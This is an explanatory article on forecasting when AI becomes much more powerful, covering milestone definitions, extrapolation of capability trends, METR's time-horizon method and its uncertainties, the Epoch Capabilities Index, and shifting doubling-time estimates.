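# Forecasting how soon AI becomes much more powerful: trends, dates and planning

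## What is being forecast, and the argument in outline

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach specified levels of ability. Its older methods are surveys of researchers and comparisons between computers and the human brain. Forecasters now also use prediction markets, models of the growth of computing power, and extrapolations from the measured abilities of successive AI systems. A "timeline" is a person's or a model's set of probabilities for when a given level of AI will arrive. Many forecasters think that powerful AI, meaning AI that matches or beats top human experts at most intellectual work, is likely within a few years. Timing now matters to governments because many precautions take years to prepare.

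### What the milestones mean

The phrase "powerful AI" comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can work alone on tasks that last days or weeks. The hardware that trained the system must also be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Summaries often omit this last condition, which matters because a single expert-level system that cost as much to run as an expert's salary would change far less.

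Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the older and vaguer term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, lists eight definitions. One, from OpenAI's founding charter, is based on performance on most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. On its scale, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. A system can beat every human at some subjects and still fail this test, because it has to match a well-educated adult across the whole range of abilities, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out.

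Some researchers would rather drop the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for this partly on the ground that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it would not show that an AI is general. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI, makes a milder criticism, reported by Antena 3 from *The Guardian* in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. He says the term made sense when AI systems only played chess or Go, but means less now that they are already fairly general. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord defends the idea by comparing it to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley know what "inside the cloud" means and are right to bring ropes, even though they will start to argue about whether they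 have arrived when they reach the first thin mist.

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world, usually a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some forecasters quantify this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord uses the term more loosely, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

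The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*, has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could pass this milestone while still employing all its engineers and finding them useful. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends the idea to all of AI research, including choosing which experiments are worth running. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or surpasses the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. According to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to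 prepare.

One person's forecasts for these milestones can be years apart. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave even odds of Automated Coder by 2032. A few weeks later his even-odds date for TED-AI was January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Two accurate reports of when he expected AI to "arrive" could therefore have differed by three years. He has since moved to much earlier dates. The gaps between more advanced milestones are even less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates a 25% chance that the wait between AGI and an AI that could deliver a century of technological progress in one year will be under two years, and a 25% chance that it will be over fifty.

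Forecasters can also seem to disagree when they are predicting different stages of the same process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

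Definitions do not explain all the differences between forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to economic deployment. But the AI Futures Project says the second question was about when all occupations become *automatable*, and a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. If that reading is right, much of the 69-year gap reflects how respondents reacted to the wording, and neither date deserves much weight.

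### From a trend to a forecast

A measured trend records only the past. The best-known one comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

The record shows roughly exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If the quantity starts at Q₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is Q₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). Something that starts at one hour and doubles every four months reaches 8 hours after a year, 64 after two years and 512 after three. If the doubling time is two months longer, at six months, it reaches only 64 hours after three years, an eighth as much.

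On an ordinary graph, the early points of an exponential curve look almost flat and the later ones soon run off the top. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 hours is as long as the step from 32 to 64. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and an upward bend means that the doublings are getting faster. The axis also makes the fit look better than it is, because a model that misses the line by a factor of two still appears quite close to it.

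Extrapolation extends a trend line beyond the last data point. The forecaster counts the doublings needed to get from the present value to a target, then multiplies by the doubling time. The AI Futures Project gives a deliberately simple example in its *AI Futures Model*. At the end of 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, which is a doubling every 5.9 months. To reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold, or double 12.3 times. At the same rate, that would take six years, until the end of 2031. However, the group itself notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

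The same trend can be extrapolated in many ways, which can give different dates. In the same post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, tried several curves on METR's data while holding his other assumptions fixed. A curve that bends upward gave a date of 2029 for Automated Coder, a straight line gave 2034, and a straight line with the faster doubling time of recent models gave 2030.

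A probability forecast has to weigh all these lines, along with the chance that the whole method is wrong. Lifland's version of the model had a median of late 2030 for Automated Coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly because earlier models had contained unnoticed mistakes and because training data might run short. The result is a spread of probability over years, which is nearly always lopsided because powerful AI cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades later than expected. Some invented numbers show the shape.

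| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| 2031–2050 | 40% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | |

The mode, the most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date with even odds on either side, is the end of 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2050. A forecaster with these beliefs could truthfully name 2028 as the most likely year and also say that AI will probably not have arrived by the end of that year.

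Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for TED-AI, which has a mode of 2028, a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to somewhere past 2050. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, treated 2027 as the most likely year, while Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028. In January 2026 several newspapers confused the two measures, comparing the old mode with new figures based on medians, and reported a long postponement. His median had moved later by two to three years, to December 2030.

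A scenario is a single detailed story of how events could go, and its details make it improbable even when its outline is not. Ten independent details with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all coming true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the team tried to choose the most likely course on the most important points, then had to fill in specifics it thought unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals. The AI Futures Project presents its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus calls *AI 2027* a work of fiction, which is right about its form but doesn't change the underlying probabilities.

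### The argument that powerful AI is near

Forecasts of powerful AI within a few years mostly rest on some version of this argument:

1. Measured AI capability grows exponentially.
2. What drives the growth, chiefly more computing power and better methods, will last some years more.
3. Progress on tests carries over to the work that matters.
4. Few doublings remain between today's systems and powerful AI.
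5. Therefore powerful AI has a substantial probability of arriving within a few years.

In Amodei's short version of the argument, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential continues, which he calls uncertain but supported by a decade's record. That condition includes the third and fourth premises without stating them, though he offers some evidence for the third by reporting that some of the strongest engineers he knows now hand over almost all their coding to AI. He adds that AI already speeds up the building of the next AI, which would bring the date closer, but the argument doesn't depend on this. Amodei sells the technology he is forecasting, which is a reason to discount his view, but he also sees it before outsiders do, which is a reason to take it seriously.

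The conclusion can be worth taking seriously even if the premises are uncertain. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, gets a 41% chance of all four being true. At 60% each, the figure falls to 13%. The chance of powerful AI could be higher than these figures, because it could also arrive in a way the argument leaves out, such as through a new method that makes progress faster than the trend. To dismiss the conclusion altogether, a critic has to be fairly sure that some particular premise is false.

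Few people deny that the curves rise, so disputes about the first premise are mostly about what the tests measure. Those who doubt the second premise point out that chips, electricity, investment and skilled people could all run short. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far, which supports extrapolating a few years ahead but not thirty. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. By November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, were explaining an acceleration instead. This is evidence against the doubters, though it covers only a year.

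The third premise meets the most resistance. Antena 3 reports that Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told *The Guardian* that AI would need many more practical skills to handle the complexity of the real world, and that the world's inertia would delay any complete change in society. A lack of practical skills would count directly against the premise, because it would mean that test scores overstate ability. Inertia delays the consequences of the capability but has little bearing on when it first exists. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, relies more on inertia, arguing that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects.

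The problem with the fourth premise is that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo had earlier wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years. A hundred years is 1,200 months, only about ten doublings more than one month, so at four months per doubling it would be reached roughly three and a half years later. Exponential growth therefore means the date depends little on the target, but this does not help if the measurement never captures the skills that matter.

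People also accept the conclusion to different degrees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should have shortened, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he gives somewhat less than even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, well outside the range of those who expect it soon. He still gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, which is substantial for an event of this size.

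### How "long" timelines became short

Expected timelines to advanced AI have shortened across the whole range of opinion. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the change in an April 2025 essay in her newsletter *Rising Tide*, "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short". She recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years and that preparation should therefore begin. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years and thought preparation was a waste of time. As late as 2016, one author wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By the time of Toner's essay, many defenders of "long" timelines were talking about 10 or 20 years.

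The community's median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus has moved the same way, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. The site's criteria, however, set a lower bar than many definitions do. Forecasters also read one another, so a shift in their consensus is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be. These forecasters also follow AI closely, and people in other fields may see things differently. One reader of Toner's essay replied that when someone recently asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes".

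## How AI capability is measured so that it can be plotted over time

The argument for powerful AI within a few years starts from a rising curve of AI capability. Plotting that curve requires a measure that works for both weak and strong systems, which ordinary benchmark scores don't provide. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them, and it can't distinguish between systems that all score near zero or near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, so their scores wouldn't show the gap between them.

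A benchmark is saturated once the best systems score close to its maximum. Most benchmarks saturate within years and some within months. Researchers then write a harder test, on which the same systems score near the bottom. The historical record is therefore a series of short S-shaped curves, each on its own percentage scale. If one model scores 90% on the old test and its successor scores 10% on the new one, the two scores don't measure how much better the successor is. Test designers also tend to pick questions that current models fail, so low starting scores are partly due to how the questions were chosen.

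METR, the testing organisation behind the time-horizon trend, replaces percentage scores with a measure from outside the tests, the time skilled people take to do the tasks. The research group Epoch AI instead estimates how hard the various tests are relative to one another.

### The time horizon, step by step

METR's method first appeared in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to models going back to GPT-2. The paper's 170 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between one minute and 30 hours. They include fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and writing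 a script that converts data between two formats, given only examples (56 minutes). The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A program can score every task.

METR then paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times), which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, and for 21 tasks METR had to rely on researchers' estimates of the length.

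The AI then attempts each task about eight times. It works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and use tools. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at a human level of performance.

An AI's success rate generally falls as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the success rate plotted against the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as

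p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *p*(*t*) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*. The fit chooses the numbers *h* and *β* separately for each AI, taking the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When *t* equals *h*, the ratio inside the bracket is 1 and the chance of success is one half, whatever the value of *β*. So *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, sets how steeply success falls away on either side.

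Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% the bracket comes to 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts each of 50 tasks eight times. There are ten tasks at each of five lengths, and all tasks carry equal weight.

| Human time | Successes out of 80 | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
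| 4 minutes | 74 | 92.5% | 93.75% |
| 15 minutes | 66 | 82.5% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 38 | 47.5% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 18 | 22.5% | 20% |
| 15 hours | 4 | 5% | 6.25% |

The best-fitting curve has *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 1. The model's 50% horizon is therefore an hour. It succeeded in slightly under half of its one-hour attempts, but the fit uses all five rows. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of that hour, or 15 minutes. With a flatter curve, such as *β* = 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be an hour but the 80% horizon would drop to six minutes.

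An AI's time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, though people often misread it as how long the AI can work on its own. An AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. Its chance of success isn't even on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

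### How far to trust a single reading

METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which redraws the data at random thousands of times (first the task families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts) and repeats the fit each time. Its width therefore mostly shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite.

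Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, wrote a note for METR in January 2026 because he thought readers were overstating the method's precision. He said he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Earlier estimates had usually been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, but the test suite was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. Shashwat Goel had made a similar complaint in *How to game the METR plot* (2025), noting that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 had their horizons. Kwa also stressed that a horizon applies to a particular kind of work. The same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight.

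In early 2026, METR released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
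| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |

The extra tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by more than half and GPT-5's rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the different mix of tasks and to chance.

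The weakest figure in the table is the number of long tasks that people completed under timed conditions, which is 5 out of 31. METR estimates the lengths of the other 26, and these estimates can be badly off. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticizes the dataset for listing the easy version of a task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry compared METR's estimates with real timings for tasks that had both, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

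These errors don't simply cancel out, because the longest recorded task times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Barry's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though he couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raises the horizons, because a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included these failures and found that horizons rose by 28–47%. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers a cheaper alternative to timing more people. It estimates each task's difficulty from how AI models perform on it, then converts difficulty to human time using tasks whose length is already known. Any error in that conversion would carry over to the new tasks.

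METR also made a mistake in fitting the curves. Until 3 March 2026, its software included a penalty on large values of *β*, a common statistical method for discouraging extreme results. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat, which moved the point where strong models' curves cross the 50% line further to the right. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

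Even the corrected curve can give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. Barry took the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours, and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The horizon fell to 9 hours. A steep logistic curve assigns a probability near zero to failure on a very easy task, so even a few such failures make the fitted curve flatter. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. In the same test, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

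The slips are also relevant to the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. In the original paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, nearly eleven times shorter than the 50% horizon, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* inferred that the model mainly stood out on longer tasks. Some of that gap probably comes from the shape of the fitted curve. Both horizons are read off the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent check on the 50% one. Businesses might care more about a 99% horizon, but Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

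By spring 2026 the method was close to saturation, the problem it was meant to avoid. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and none in the newer suite exceeded 30 hours. When a model solves nearly everything, there are few failures to show where its success rate would cross 50%, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Barry tried a range of reasonable curves for Opus 4.6 and got 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the model's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because it did very well on five public research problems. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that AI's most famous chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May METR added Claude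 Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since published results from a new suite that includes some tasks far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

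These problems distort the individual readings more than the trend. If a suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth from one model to the next changes little. The range of horizons is also enormous. Kwa notes that because later models' horizons are measured in hours, it makes almost no difference whether GPT-2's was half a second or three seconds. His remaining worry, which he credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham, is the shortage of timings for the longest tasks. If METR systematically misjudges how long those tasks take, the most recent part of the curve could have the wrong slope.

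### Putting many tests on one scale

Ho and colleagues built the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which needs no human timings. They assume that every model has a single ability *C*, and that every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A model's expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, so a small gain in ability raises the score a lot.

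None of the three quantities is known at the start, but they can be estimated together if some models take more than one test. An invented example has three models and two tests, both with a slope of 1. The oldest model scores 50% on the easy test and the middle one scores 88%, which the formula converts to a gap of two units. On the hard test, the middle model scores 27%, which places it one unit below the test's difficulty, and the newest scores 73%, which places it one unit above. If the easy test's difficulty is set to 0, the oldest model's ability is 0, the middle model's is 2, the hard test's difficulty is 3 and the newest model's ability is 4. The oldest and newest models are therefore four units apart, even though no test was given to both.

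Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the whole scale while shrinking the slopes to match, so they fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch's public index, the ECI, uses different units, with GPT-5 at 150. Its zero point is also arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say that one model's ECI is "10% higher" than another's.

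A single capability score hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models beat the prediction on GeoBench. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because almost every model scores near zero on them and the data can't distinguish very hard from impossibly hard. The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. Comparing old models with new ones depends on tests that cover both, which Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes as the limiting factor in its own analysis of the trend.

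Still, the ECI and the time horizon agree well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation, and each additional unit of ability corresponded to a horizon about 40 times longer. A steady rise on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so the two graphs, seen separately, could give quite different impressions of how fast AI is improving.

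### Whether the units are equal

Gregory Lewis (2026) starts from that discrepancy in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*. He argues that words such as "exponential", "accelerating" and "slowing" only make sense on a scale whose units are all the same size. Temperature has such a scale, because the step from 1°C to 2°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 21°C. But if one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, though we can't conclude that she is 50% better. Lewis thinks AI measurements likewise put models in roughly the right order but don't show how large the gaps between them are.

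Lewis says the size of the gaps between ECI scores depends on the assumed formula. With a logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same improvement as going from 73% to 88%. If the score instead rose in a straight line with ability, the first step would be about one and a half times the second. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with the ends cut off, and it fitted the data as well as the logistic curve did. Lewis accepts that the choice barely alters the broad picture. He worries more that people design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the measure changes along with the ability it measures. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times steeper on average than older ones. They concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the "reasoning" models that arrived at the same time. He suspects that this produced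 some of the apparent acceleration of 2024 in both the ECI and METR's data, where the faster growth begins roughly where the one-step tasks give way to the longer HCAST ones. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could leave the same pattern.

Lewis offers an explanation for the exponential growth in time horizons. The share of METR's tasks that the best models complete has risen roughly linearly, and each gain of about six percentage points corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. The growth becomes exponential when the score is converted into human time. This may be because, in studies of human test-takers, the time a person needs rises exponentially as problems get harder for them. A child who hasn't learned the times tables might take a minute over a sum that an adult answers in a second, but the adult isn't sixty times better at mathematics in any ordinary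 sense. If this is right, steady gains in AI ability would look exponential in human hours because of how people respond to difficulty.

Lewis illustrates this with two Claude models. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes after METR's correction, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes gained in one version change would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that the example is partly unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and the interval around its estimate was very wide. Also, whenever a quantity more than doubles, the increase is larger than everything before it, even if the quantity has perfectly good units, like a bank balance. But few people would accept the conclusion about AI, so he seems right that a horizon of twice the length shouldn't be read as twice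 the capability.

The best reply is to give up that reading and keep the trend. METR's curve has equal units in the sense that each doubling of the horizon *h* multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, long or short. These odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (*h*/*t*)^β, where *t* is the task's length, so the factor is 2^β. In the worked example, where β = 1, a rise in the horizon from one hour to two would improve the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 on a one-hour task and from 1:4 to 1:2 on a four-hour task. This requires the slope β to be the same for all models, and Barry found that a single shared slope predicted results on unseen task families better than separate slopes did.

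METR's time-horizon method also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship instead of assuming a straight line. It was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch mainly affects models of the GPT-4 era. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of ability directly, without converting them to human time. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (an R²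 of 0.996, where 1 is an exact match).

Nguyen and Fithian's result partly supports both sides. As Lewis suspected, the quantity that grows steadily is closer to the logarithm of the horizon than to the horizon itself. But the steady growth is a finding about AI models, because the fit doesn't use their release dates. The reply can't show that the odds of passing METR's tests measure capability in general. Lewis anticipates this problem and calls such a scale "the right ruler for the wrong thing", while Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work.

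A forecaster can manage without a scale of general capability. The forecast that AI will complete month-long software tasks by a certain date concerns an event, which doesn't depend on how the vertical axis is labelled. Human time is a convenient label because, as Toby Ord observes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), it provides a common measure for very different tasks, and employers already buy labour by the hour. Lewis replies that the forecast's significance then depends entirely on the threshold, and someone still has to show that a month-long horizon would have the consequences people expect. The choice of scale also matters when the forecaster extends the line, since a line that is straight on one scale bends on another. The logarithm of human time has given a fairly straight line so far, which is some reason to trust it, but Nguyen and Fithian see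 no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours must continue the pattern. AI could progress from week-long to month-long tasks with very little improvement in ability if there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises with task length, or it could take years if difficulty rises steeply.

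## How a trend is fitted and extended into the future

To extend the time-horizon record, a forecaster plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic axis and draws the straight line that passes closest to the points. The line stands for exponential growth:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

Here *h₀* is the horizon at some starting date *t₀*, and *d* is the doubling time. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into the equation of a line:

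log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + (t − t₀)/d

The slope is 1/*d*, so a line that climbs a quarter of a doubling each month has a doubling time of four months. To find when the horizon will reach some target *H*, the forecaster rearranges the equation:

t − t₀ = d × log₂(H/h₀)

METR fits its line by least squares, choosing the slope and height that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points. The gaps are measured in the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same whether a model's horizon is three seconds or three hours. METR uses only models that beat every earlier one, to track the best AI available at each date.

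A trend line drawn through only two models is unreliable because its slope depends heavily on each measurement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, and GPT-5 came out 164 days later. On METR's original tasks, their time horizons were 56 and 138 minutes, which is 1.3 doublings, or one every 126 days. On METR's larger task suite from early 2026, their horizons were 60 and 214 minutes, which is 1.8 doublings, or one every 89 days. A line fitted to a dozen models depends much less on any two of them.

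### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues published a trend line running from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a doubling time of about seven months. They noted that the pace might have quickened in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only six data points supported this faster pace.

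In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically. METR recalculated the trend when it enlarged its task suite in early 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues used new and harder tasks to estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching 27 hours.

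| Date of estimate | Models released | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | Original 170 | About 7 months |
| August 2025 (Greenblatt) | January to August 2025 | Original 170 | 4.4 months |
| Early 2026 | 2019 to late 2025 | Original 170 | 6.4 months |
| Early 2026 | 2023 to late 2025 | Original 170 | 5.4 months |
| Early 2026 | 2023 to late 2025 | Enlarged 228 | 4.3 months |
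| Early 2026 | 2024 to late 2025 | Original 170 | 3.6 months |
| Early 2026 | 2024 to late 2025 | Enlarged 228 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | Public models up to autumn 2026 | New suite with longer tasks | 3.6 months |

Much of the apparent fall in doubling time comes from the choice of years. In early 2026 METR could have truthfully reported a doubling time of 6.4 months or 2.9 months, depending on where the line began and which tasks it used. A shorter window shows a change of pace sooner but includes fewer models. METR had re-measured only 14 models on the enlarged suite, 11 of which had set records, and the line from 2024 onwards used fewer still. News reports often mix up the figures. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says the original chart found a doubling time of four months, but it found seven.

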